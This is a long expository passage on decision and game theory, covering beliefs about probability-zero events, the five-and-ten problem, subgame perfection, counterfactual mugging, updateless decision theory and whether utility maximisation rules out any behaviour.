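Another approach is to give the agent conditional beliefs from the start, without deriving them from unconditional ones. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces this idea to Popper and de Finetti in the 1930s. Roger Myerson brought it into game theory in 1986 under the name "conditional probability system". Such a system contains a number μ(V | U) for each event V and each event U that the agent might learn. Given any U, these numbers must behave like ordinary probabilities and give U itself a probability of 1. They must also satisfy a chain rule: if V is part of X and X is part of U, then

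μ(V | U) = μ(V | X) × μ(X | U).

The agent could, for instance, have μ(up | blue) = 0.4 even though blue has probability zero. The chain rule requires its beliefs about probability-zero events to be consistent with each other. Suppose white light also has probability zero and μ(blue | blue or white) = 0.5. Then the probability that the light is blue and the switch is up, given that the light is blue or white, must be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. But the rule doesn't determine the 0.4, which could be any number from 0 to 1 without contradicting the agent's beliefs about green and red light.

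This approach assumes that the agent is consistent even about events it thinks impossible. Dynamic consistency, a common requirement, is that an agent's choices after learning something agree with the plans it preferred beforehand. It doesn't constrain choices after events the agent gave probability zero, because the agent was indifferent between plans that differed only in those events. *Inertial Updating* (2023) uses a stronger axiom, Conditional Consistency, which also requires the agent's choices after learning more to agree with the plans it preferred just after a surprise.

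In 1991, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel proposed a different solution, called lexicographic probability systems. The agent has a sequence of probability distributions, μ₀, μ₁ and so on, in decreasing order of importance. It compares options by their expected utility under μ₀, uses μ₁ only to break ties, and uses μ₂ to break any ties that remain. In the tree, let μ₀ assign probability 1 to the agent acting as intended, and let μ₁ assign probability 1 to it slipping at the first point. With utility function U, "take A, then B" and "take A, then C" both have expected utility 10 under μ₀. Under μ₁, the first has 6 and the second has 0, so the agent prefers the policy with B.

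To update a lexicographic probability system, the agent drops every distribution that gave the observed event probability zero and conditions the rest. Halpern suggests thinking of the distributions as a series of hypotheses. An agent that sees blue light might discard the hypothesis that the lamp works normally and turn to the next hypothesis, perhaps that someone has replaced the bulb. When there are finitely many states and the hypotheses don't overlap, these systems are equivalent to conditional probability systems.

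Lexicographic probability systems with overlapping hypotheses can express preferences that conditional probabilities can't. In one of Halpern's examples, an agent thinks two states are equally likely under μ₀, but μ₁ gives all its weight to the first state. The agent prefers a bet on the first state to a bet on the second that pays the same, but switches if the second bet pays even slightly more.

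*Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (2022) points out that conditional lexicographic systems give every event positive probability at some level. An agent with the lexicographic system above therefore prefers the policy with B to the policy with C from the start, so its best policy in advance already includes a good choice at the second point. An agent with a conditional probability system is indifferent between the two policies in advance, and prefers B only once it imagines being at the second point.

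A single expected value can't represent the lexicographic agent's preferences. *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (2016) notes that Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's result comes from relaxing the Archimedean axiom, under which a small enough chance of something worse can't reverse a preference. The lexicographic agent violates this axiom because any chance of getting 9 instead of 10 at the first point, however small, outweighs the difference between B and C. For an agent with a real tremble of 0.001, that chance would have to exceed about 0.6% to outweigh the difference.

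### The five-and-ten problem

These methods supply beliefs about unreached histories, but they don't ensure that the beliefs are true. A false belief can keep an agent from discovering that it is false. For example, a driver who thinks a bridge on the shortest route is closed takes a longer road every day. Everything she sees on that road matches her expectations, and she never learns that the bridge has reopened.

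Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss a case in which an agent's knowledge of itself leads it to a worse choice. The agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will take the $5, its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is undefined. A conditional probability system could fill this gap with the belief that taking the $10 would pay nothing. Given this belief, taking the $5 is the best choice, so the agent takes it, as it predicted.

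The agent is optimal at every history according to its own beliefs, but under the true payoffs it isn't even optimal in advance. It loses $5 because of a mistaken belief about an action it never takes, whereas the agent with U lost nothing by planning to take C at the second point of the tree.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent can also get into this position by valid logical reasoning. Their agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

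Let S be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof of S, the agent will find it, given enough time, and take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic a statement "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
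3. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent's proof system can establish this.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and the agent takes the $5.

Limiting the agent's resources doesn't automatically block the argument, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with such limits.

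*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* attributes the problem to the agent's decision rule. In its simpler example, an agent can drink coffee (worth 1) or do something disastrous (worth −100), and it does the disastrous thing if it can prove that it will. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this, so it does. But a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. This is a fair criticism of the program, but it doesn't provide a better rule. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and takes whichever action they support. It takes the $10 in the simple case. But if someone rewrites the environment's code so that it does the same thing but is harder to analyse, the misleading proof can be the shorter one.

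It is also not enough for the agent to be slightly unsure what it will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Conditional on taking the better action, the agent is damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the better action looks worse. Every probability is well defined, but the agent's tremble is correlated with a fact that matters to it, just as slips were more common when the switch was down.

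Wyeth and Hutter find a related weakness in joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its observations with a single distribution. This distribution gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never has to divide by zero. Yet even in an environment where each observation copies the agent's last action, some sequences of actions would prevent the agent's predictions from converging on the right answer. Perhaps only an adversary would choose such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own policy would. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Wyeth and Hutter meant joint AIXI to illustrate such failures, not to solve them.

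An infinitesimal tremble that is independent of everything else would give the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. In an online discussion of the problem, Garrabrant objects that this assumes what needs explaining. Conditioning on such a tremble amounts to changing the agent's action from outside, so whoever sets up the problem has already decided what stays the same when the action changes.

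### Exploration

A learning agent can correct its beliefs by trying the actions it thinks are bad. Demski and Garrabrant discuss epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with at least a small probability. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten choice every day and picks at random on 2% of days. As long as it wrongly prefers the $5, it takes the $10 about once in 100 days, and a single try is enough to correct its belief. The chance that it hasn't tried the $10 after 300 days is about 5%.

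Even after the agent learns the truth, it still takes the $5 on 1% of days, which costs it an average of 5 cents a day. It could explore less over time, but would then be slower to notice if the payoffs changed. In the tree, an agent with U loses at least 4 each time it visits the second point, because it gives up 10 for at most 6. A vanishingly small tremble avoids these losses but provides no data. Some actions, such as one that would destroy the agent, are too dangerous to try even once.

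Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. The agent can prevent such predictions by taking a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. Even then, it can learn the wrong lesson if others respond to its habits, since a single unexpected act may have different consequences from the same act done regularly.

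### How much the stronger standard matters

The lemma provides the main argument against requiring optimality at every history, which is that an agent with U gains nothing by planning to take B instead of C. It could also avoid making hundreds of thousands of unused plans by waiting to see where it ends up and deciding then. This is a good argument against storing a complete policy, but not against the standard. An agent that would work out the best action if it reached the second point would take B there, so it already meets the standard.

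The usual argument for the stronger standard is that agents make mistakes. But if they do, the histories that follow those mistakes have positive probability. If the agent with U slips with probability ε, then optimality in advance, calculated correctly, already requires B. The stronger standard helps because the agent doesn't need to know ε. B is better than C for every positive ε, so an agent that meets the standard will choose B after a slip even if it wrongly believes it never slips.

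The same reasoning applies to errors in an agent's model of its environment. Shreve and Bertsekas prefer policies that are nearly optimal from every starting state because the distribution of starting states is often unknown or may change when the system runs repeatedly. A policy that suits only one distribution would have to be recomputed whenever the distribution changed. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar argument about machines that may face situations their programmers never imagined, since good performance in tests is weak evidence of good decisions in those situations.

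The standard helps less when the agent is wrong about what happens at a history than when it is wrong about how likely the history is. Suppose an agent sees blue light and believes the switch is probably down. Given that belief, it should take C. Taking C meets the standard, but the agent gets nothing if the switch is up. The agent that takes $5 every day has the same problem.

The standard is useful for prediction even if the agent never slips and its model is perfect. An observer who knows that an agent has U must assume that it chooses well at the second point to infer that it would take B there. If its policy is only optimal in advance, it might take C. Without that assumption, an observer who learned that the agent would take C also couldn't conclude that it ranks C above B, because "take A, then C" is optimal in advance for U, V and W.

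## When unreached choices affect what happens

According to the lemma in the last section, what a policy prescribes at a history it never reaches doesn't affect its expected utility. The proof assumed that outcomes depend only on the agent's actions and chance. If other people act on what they expect the agent to do, its choice at a history it never reaches can still affect what it gets.

### An entry game

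Suppose a town has one shop, the incumbent, and another firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to open a second. If the entrant opens, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war. The table gives the payoffs for two possible incumbents, one soft and one tough.

| What happens | Entrant | Soft incumbent | Tough incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 4 | 4 |
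| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 | 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. With the soft incumbent, one equilibrium is for the entrant to enter and the incumbent to accommodate. In another, the entrant stays out because it would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent's strategy is to fight. The incumbent gets 4, its best possible payoff, and planning to fight doesn't reduce this payoff as long as the entrant stays out.

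But if the entrant opened a shop, the soft incumbent would get −1 from fighting and 2 from accommodating, so it would have no reason to carry out its threat. Subgame perfection rules out equilibria that depend on such threats. A subgame is the rest of a game from some history onwards, and strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, reached or not. Only the incumbent moves after entry, so it has to accommodate. The entrant expects this and enters.

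The tough incumbent gets 3 from fighting and 2 from accommodating, so its threat to fight is credible and the entrant's staying out is subgame perfect. The tough incumbent need not make more money from a price war than the soft incumbent does. It might just enjoy driving out a rival. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, uses meritless lawsuits brought in the hope of a settlement to show that nonmonetary payoffs can affect whether a threat is credible.

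Both incumbents like "no entry" best and rank the other two outcomes in opposite orders, just as U and V agree on A and disagree about B and C. If the entrant stays out, an observer can't tell the incumbents apart, because their utility functions differ only over a choice that neither makes. That difference had no effect on what the agent got in the original tree, but here the soft incumbent gets 4 if the entrant expects a fight and 2 if it doesn't.

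The observer can also learn something about the incumbent from the entrant's behaviour. If the entrant knows the incumbent's payoffs and play is subgame perfect, the entrant's decision to stay out shows that the incumbent would rather fight than accommodate. If the entrant might be wrong about the incumbent, the observer can infer only that the entrant thinks the probability of a fight, q, is at least 2/3, since entering has an expected payoff of 2 − 3q.

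### Mistakes and beliefs

Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 and called it "perfectness". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he conceded that this name had been premature, because the definition doesn't remove every difficulty at unreached points. Suppose the entrant can open a large shop or a small one, and the soft incumbent has to respond before it learns which. Fighting gives it −1 and accommodating gives it 2 in both cases. Since the incumbent can't tell the two histories apart, the only subgame is the whole game. The threat to fight is therefore subgame perfect again, even though fighting is the worse response to either shop.

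Selten's new definition, trembling-hand perfection, solves this with the shrinking trembles described in the last section. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of strategies with such trembles and each player's choice at each point is a best response to every set of strategies in the sequence. If the entrant opens a shop by mistake with probability ε, planning to fight lowers the soft incumbent's expected payoff by 3ε, so an equilibrium with that plan is not trembling-hand perfect. Selten shows that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and that all such equilibria are subgame perfect.

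Kreps and Wilson's *Sequential Equilibria* (1982) states the requirement in terms of beliefs. Every decision must be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, so a player who can't tell some histories apart needs beliefs about which one has occurred, even at points that play never reaches. Kreps and Ramey's *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987) summarises how the definition restricts these beliefs. Beliefs at reached points follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, and those at unreached points must be limits of the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give if every action had positive probability.

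This still leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose fighting a small shop gives the incumbent 3 and fighting a large one gives it −1, while accommodating still gives it 2. If the incumbent accommodates, the entrant gets 2 from a large shop and 1 from a small one. If the incumbent fights, the entrant gets −1 from either. If the incumbent thinks that a new shop is small with probability p, fighting is worth 4p − 1, so it fights when p is above 3/4. In one sequential equilibrium, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would assume that any new shop was small and fight it. This belief is allowed because the entrant might open a small shop by mistake with probability ε and a large one with probability ε². In another, the entrant opens a large shop, and the incumbent accommodates because it expects a large shop. The incumbent has the same utility function in both equilibria but responds to entry differently,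 and in the first its belief is never tested because no one enters.

Trembling-hand perfection is slightly stricter than sequential equilibrium when there are ties. Suppose the entrant in the original game gets 0 instead of 2 when the soft incumbent accommodates. Entering is then as good as staying out, so it can be part of a sequential equilibrium. But if the incumbent fights by mistake with any positive probability δ, entering is worth −δ, and trembling-hand perfection requires the entrant to stay out. Such ties are rare, and Pimienta and Shen confirm in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that the two concepts coincide in generic games, meaning for all but exceptional combinations of payoffs.

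### Beliefs that nobody tests

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do, including at unreached points. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, require only that each player's strategy be a best response to their beliefs, and that those beliefs be right about what happens when everyone follows their strategies. Suppose the soft incumbent would accommodate a rival, but the entrant thinks it would fight. The entrant stays out, so it never learns that it was wrong, just as the driver in the last section never learned that the bridge had reopened.

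Mistakes about unreached choices can sustain outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose two firms share a market and earn 1 each. Either can sue, and a judge would then award the whole market, worth 3, to one of them, regardless of who sued. If each firm thinks the judge would favour the other, neither sues and neither finds out how the judge would rule. In a Nash equilibrium, both firms would have to respond to the same true probability p that the judge favours the first firm. The first firm would gain by suing if p is above 1/3, and the second would gain if p is below 2/3. At least one of these conditions always holds, so at least one firm would sue.

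Self-confirming equilibrium is therefore a more cautious assumption for an observer trying to explain a stable pattern of behaviour. It allows for players who have learned what usually happens but not what would happen if they acted differently.

### The objection to backward induction

In longer games, theorists usually find subgame perfect equilibria by backward induction, which means working back from the last choices. Critics object that this requires players to keep trusting each other's rationality even after someone has made a move that a rational player supposedly wouldn't make. *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998) describes this as an expectation that players will stay confident in each other "come what may".

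*Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim and Brunnschweiler, 2022) illustrates the objection with a short version of the centipede game. The players, here called Ann and Bob, can each stop the game or continue on their turn. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again.

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 0 |
| Bob stops | 1 | 3 |
| Ann stops on her second turn | 4 | 2 |
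| Nobody stops | 3 | 5 |

On her second turn, Ann would stop and get 4 instead of 3. Bob should therefore stop before her and get 3 instead of 2, so Ann should stop at once and get 2 instead of 1. But if she continues, Bob has seen her depart from backward induction once and may suspect that she will do it again. If he thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that she will continue on her second turn, continuing is at least as good for him as stopping. If Ann thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that Bob will continue, continuing is at least as good for her too. Her first move might then be rational, even though it is a mistake according to backward induction.

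In *The Power of Paradox*, Brandenburger (2001) works out such a case in a game with similar payoffs. Ann and Bob are both rational, and each believes that the other is rational, but Ann continues as a bluff. She plans to stop on her second turn and expects Bob to continue until then, because she thinks he gives even odds to her continuing on that turn. But Bob expects her to stop, so he stops first and she gets only 1. Ann wrongly thinks that Bob doubts her rationality.

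The objection applies only to games in which a player moves more than once, as Asheim and Brunnschweiler explain. If a third player, Carol, took over Ann's second turn and had the same payoffs, Bob would learn nothing about Carol from Ann's surprising first move, provided he treats their choices as independent. He should expect Carol to stop, so he should stop first. In the entry game, each player moves only once, and the incumbent can see that accommodating is better without forming any view of the entrant's rationality.

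The objection becomes relevant again if the incumbent owns shops in several towns. Suppose a soft incumbent faces three entrants in turn. By backward induction, it should accommodate all three, because fighting the last entrant would be pointless and no earlier fight could change that. But if the later entrants aren't sure whether it is soft or tough, a fight in the first town may convince them that it is tough. Fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff in the first town by 3, from 2 to −1, but it gets an extra 2 in each of the other two towns if the entrants stay out. Asheim and Brunnschweiler mention two papers from 1982 in which players build a reputation for toughness in this way. An observer who saw only the price war might conclude that the incumbent preferred fighting to accommodating, when it was fighting to influence choices in other towns.

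In defence of backward induction, Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that it gives the right outcome if it is common knowledge that every player would act rationally at every point, including points they know they won't reach. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of such rationality is not enough. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) shows that both results hold, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if the player were to reach this point" differently. Aumann judges the choice by the beliefs the player has at the start, while Stalnaker uses the beliefs the player would have after reaching the point, when Bob, for instance, might have changed his mind about Ann.

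Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, gives another reply, which avoids the disputed counterfactual. He assumes only common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Suppose play could get past Ann's first turn, and consider the furthest turn it could reach. The player who moves just before that turn knows that the game will end there, and would do better by stopping it one step earlier. Continuing would therefore be irrational at a point play actually reaches, which contradicts the assumption. So Ann must stop at once.

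Aumann notes that this weaker assumption isn't enough in every game, and the entry game shows why. If the soft incumbent would fight and the entrant knows it, the entrant is rational to stay out. The incumbent then never has to choose, so it doesn't act irrationally at any point that play reaches. To rule out this threat, theorists have to assume something about what the incumbent would choose if the entrant came in.

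### Predictors

Subgame perfection removes the soft incumbent's threat to fight because the incumbent can reconsider after entry, and the entrant knows this. If instead the entrant can reliably predict the incumbent's policy, and enters only if it predicts accommodation, a policy of fighting gives the incumbent 4 and a policy of accommodating gives it 2. The soft incumbent's best policy in advance is therefore to fight after entry, even though fighting would be a bad choice at that history, which it never reaches. The lemma fails here because if the incumbent switches from fighting to accommodating, the entrant enters and the incumbent loses 2.

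*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives a general model of such cases. It calls parties whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy "dependants". If the agent's policy is π₀, dependant j follows

πⱼ = Fⱼ(π₀),

where Fⱼ is a function that describes the dependence. In the entry game, F turns "fight" into "stay out" and "accommodate" into "enter".

Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) shows that the same thing can happen at histories the agent does reach. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed tails. Assuming that its utility is simply the amount of money it ends up with,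 a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. But once the agent has seen tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

The agent reaches tails with probability one half whichever policy it follows, so the problem here doesn't depend on unreached histories. Paying is optimal before the coin toss, but refusing is optimal after tails, so no policy is optimal at every history.

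Switching from paying to refusing changes expected utility by 50 − 5,000 = −4,950, because refusing saves $100 on tails but loses $10,000 on heads, and each has a probability of one half. The lemma's equation gives only the gain of ½ × 100 = 50. It holds only if two policies that differ only after tails lead to the same outcome after heads, and here they don't. Paying can be better even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If its predictions are right with probability q, paying is better in advance whenever 5,000 × (2q − 1) is more than 50, or q is above 0.505.

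The lemma also assumes that the chance of reaching a history doesn't depend on what the agent would do there. A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes violates this assumption. One box contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a predictor that is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box. An agent that sees the million gains an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. But an agent that always takes both sees the million only 1% of the time and averages $11,000, while one that always leaves the $1,000 averages $990,000.

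Agents that learn from experience can have trouble with such problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn the value of each action and choose accordingly. When the environment depends on their policy, these agents can settle only on a policy that is "ratifiable", meaning still best once the environment has responded to it. Paying Omega isn't ratifiable because, even if Omega expects payment, the agent learns each time the coin lands tails that it would be $100 better off if it refused.

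### Updateless choice and its critics

Some decision theorists think the agent should pay Omega. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the policy that is best from its original point of view and follows it without updating on what it has seen. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy this way performs better than conditioning on observations whenever the two give different answers. An updateless agent can always pick a policy that acts as if it had conditioned on everything it saw, but an agent that always conditions can't pick every policy. Updateless agents therefore do at least as well on average, measured before the coin lands, though this doesn't establish that the average is the right measure for someone who has already seen tails.

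*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) explains why a prediction can depend on a decision without any signal passing between them. The predictor works out what the agent's decision procedure will produce, so the agent shouldn't imagine acting differently while assuming that the prediction would stay the same. This alone doesn't justify paying Omega after the coin lands tails. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing a policy instead of an action isn't enough if the agent still conditions on its observations. Given tails, a policy of paying is worth −100 and a policy of refusing is worth 0. Paying is justified only if the agent keeps giving heads a probability of one half, even though it knows that the coin landed tails.

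Critics find this hard to accept. In the discussion below Nesov's post, one commenter asks why anyone should use an old probability when they have a better one. Another replies that if Omega were about to announce that it had withheld $10,000 because the agent would have refused to pay, the agent would wish it were the kind that pays. A third objects that this can no longer happen, because the coin has already landed tails. They can all agree that a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, and that an agent who learns of the game by then should commit itself, for instance by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if it refuses to pay. Under that contract, paying is also the best choice after tails, because the agent loses $100 instead of $1,000. They disagree about whether an agent that never had the chance to sign should act as if it had.

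Many people find paying more natural if Omega is a regular part of life, a framing LessWrong attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky. But if paying now makes a reward more likely in the next round, even an agent that ignores counterfactual benefits has an ordinary reason to pay. Nesov rules this out by having Omega make the offer only once.

Another objection in the discussion uses "No-mega", a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Defenders of paying can reply that the problem mentions only Omega's offer. That is a good answer to the puzzle as Nesov posed it, but it also shows that the updateless answer depends on what the agent expected before it met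 anyone. Demski and Garrabrant add that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, which real agents can't.

They also describe a card game that has the same structure but doesn't need a perfect predictor. Alice gets a high or a low card at random and may show it. She then loses p² dollars, where p is the probability her opponent assigns to the card being high. If the card is low, showing it reduces p from 1/2 to 0 and saves her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, her opponent will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she has one. Her average loss is then 50 cents, twice what it would be if she never showed a card. To keep high cards secret, she also has to hide low ones, even when she holds one and would gain by showing it.

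An observer who saw Alice hide a low card, or saw an updateless agent give Omega $100, could easily conclude from that act alone, wrongly, that they don't mind losing money. To see that they do mind, the observer has to know what they would have gained if the card had been high or the coin had landed heads.

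## Whether maximising some utility function rules out any behaviour

If an observer can choose what a utility function depends on, they can find one that fits any behaviour, including Alice keeping her card hidden or an agent paying Omega $100. It is then unclear whether saying that an agent maximises some utility function rules out any behaviour.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah describes a utility function that makes any given policy optimal. For each history h and action a, let

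u(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes a at h, and 0 otherwise,

and let the agent's utility be the sum over all steps. Over ten steps the policy scores 10. No policy can score more, and any policy that acts differently at a history it reaches scores less. This works for a robot that just twitches, and for a commuter who cycles only when it rains. If a policy randomises, the function can give 1 to every action the policy might take.

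The policy is also optimal at every history, reached or not, because following it from any point scores 1 at each remaining step. The construction needs a small change if the agent can end the process early. A policy that stops at once scores 1, but an agent could depart from it once, scoring 0, then follow it for five more steps and score 5. Scoring every step after the first departure as 0 fixes this.

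The construction undermines a familiar argument that agents with inconsistent preferences lose money. Suppose an agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If it cares only about its location and its money, it has wasted $150, but it may have wanted the round trip. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an airline hasn't tricked someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

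Shah's function doesn't help predict what an agent will do, because writing it down requires already knowing the policy. It is also no shorter than the policy. For the ten-step problem in the section on unreached histories, it needs an entry for each of the 349,525 histories at which the agent acts. Ordinary utility functions are useful because they are short. With 100 outcomes, 100 numbers determine all 4,950 choices between two outcomes and all choices between lotteries over them.

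Shah thinks that sufficiently intelligent AI systems may well pursue goals, but that this doesn't follow from expected utility theory alone. Some people had argued that such systems would maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah thinks this argument also requires an assumption about what the systems care about.

### A theorem about final states

John Wentworth and David Lorell prove that utility maximisation rules out some policies if utility depends only on the final state. In their MDP, which runs for a fixed number of steps, the agent sees the current state and its action fully determines the next one. Since a constant utility function makes every policy optimal, they ask which policies are optimal for some non-constant function.

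Suppose an agent has a policy for a building with three doors and three prize rooms, where v denotes the value of each room.

| Door | Rooms it leads to | Room the agent takes | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | A, B | A | v(A) ≥ v(B) |
| Side | A, B, C | B | v(B) ≥ v(A) and v(B) ≥ v(C) |
| Back | B, C | C | v(C) ≥ v(B) |

The choices at the front and side doors require A and B to have the same value, and those at the side and back doors require the same of B and C. So only a constant function makes this policy optimal at every door.

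When there are more steps, the proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state s at time t is the highest value the agent can still reach from it:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1),

where s′ ranges over the states that the agent can move to from s. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest V. Suppose it moves to x when it could have moved to y, but at the same time step in a different state it would move to y when it could have moved to x. Then x and y must have the same V. Because the policy is optimal, V at x is the value of the final state the policy would reach from x, and likewise for y. The conflict therefore forces two final states to have equal values. If chains of these equalities connect all the final states, only a constant function is left.

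Choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A at three different doors has the same effect. If the agent's choices don't force all the final states to have equal utility, some non-constant utility function makes the policy optimal. We can find one by grouping the final states that must have equal utility, ranking the groups so that chosen ones come above rejected ones, and giving higher-ranked groups higher utilities. For example, if the agent took B at the back door instead of C, its policy would be optimal with utilities of 1 for A and B and 0 for C.

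The argument doesn't depend on anyone trading with the agent or exploiting it, and the agent doesn't have to be perfect. If each choice in the building is within 0.1 of the best available, A and B can differ by at most 0.1, and A and C by at most 0.2.

### Doors the agent never uses

The conflicting choices in the proof occur at the same step but in different states, so a single run can include at most one of them. If the agent always arrives at the front door, it always takes A, and a utility function that assigns 1 to A and 0 to the other rooms makes its policy optimal when judged in advance. The same method works for any single run if the function assigns 1 to the final state the agent reached and 0 to all the others.

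The theorem therefore rules out policies only because it requires them to be optimal at every state, including at doors the agent may never use. If the agent arrives at each door on some days, the policy only needs to be optimal in advance, because the agent then faces all three choices. An observer could also see all three, but would have to assume that the agent values the rooms the same way every day.

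Steven Byrnes points out that the theorem is empty if the agent always starts in the same place and paths never merge. In the tree from the first section, for example, each of the four policies that don't randomise is optimal at both points for one of the functions U, V, X and −U from the earlier examples. Even requiring the agent to choose optimally at points it doesn't reach rules out none of these policies, because the agent never meets the same options by two different routes.

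If physics preserves every detail of the past, then paths never merge in the real world either, and a wish never to use one's little finger could in principle be rewritten as an extremely detailed preference about the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. Byrnes considers this a technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, different paths do lead to the same state. For example, someone who cares only about what a ledger records on that date can do anything they like for years and then alter the ledger.

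Paths also stop merging if the description of a state includes how the agent got there. Suppose room A is straight ahead from the front door and room B is straight ahead from the side door. Taking A from the front and B from the side, which seems contradictory, is an optimal policy if each room is worth 5 and the agent gets an extra 3 for walking straight ahead. Entering A by the front door or B by the side door is then worth 8, and the other two combinations are worth 5. Shah's construction does this for every choice by treating each history as a separate outcome. Rewards before the final step would also make any policy optimal if they outweighed everything that came later.

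A utility function that excludes history can't represent many sensible aims. Shah gives the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. To apply the theorem to an agent, one needs some reason to think the agent cares only about the end result.

The theorem also requires the agent to see the whole state. Its proof doesn't cover agents with incomplete information, whose choices depend on their beliefs and who may act differently just to leave themselves a reminder. Suppose a prize is in one of two rooms, A or B, and signs at the front and side doors show which. An observer who can't see the signs may watch the agent go from the front door to A one day and from the side door to B the next, and think its preferences conflict when it was only following the signs.

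The table shows when utility maximisation rules out a policy in a deterministic problem with one starting state. It excludes constant functions.

| What utility may depend on | Policy must be optimal in advance | Policy must be optimal at every history |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Rules out nothing | Rules out nothing |
| Only the final state | Rules out nothing | Rules out some policies if paths merge |

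Economists have a similar result about shopping, where the conflicting choices can all be actual ones. Afriat's theorem, discussed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), states that choices from budgets are consistent with utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears, although four apples and two pears would have cost only $8. The prices then swap, and the shopper spends $10 on four apples and two pears, although the original basket would now cost $8. These purchases violate the axiom, because if the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, each basket would have to be better than the other. A utility function that could also depend on prices would easily fit both purchases. *Revealed Rationality* considers using such tests to evaluate models, but warns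 that choices can pass them even if the beliefs and utility function behind them are terrible.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

People often cite "coherence theorems" to support the stronger claim that agents that don't act as if they maximised expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem establishes this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, doesn't involve dominated strategies. Arguments that agents who violate its axioms will lose out rely on further assumptions.

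Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

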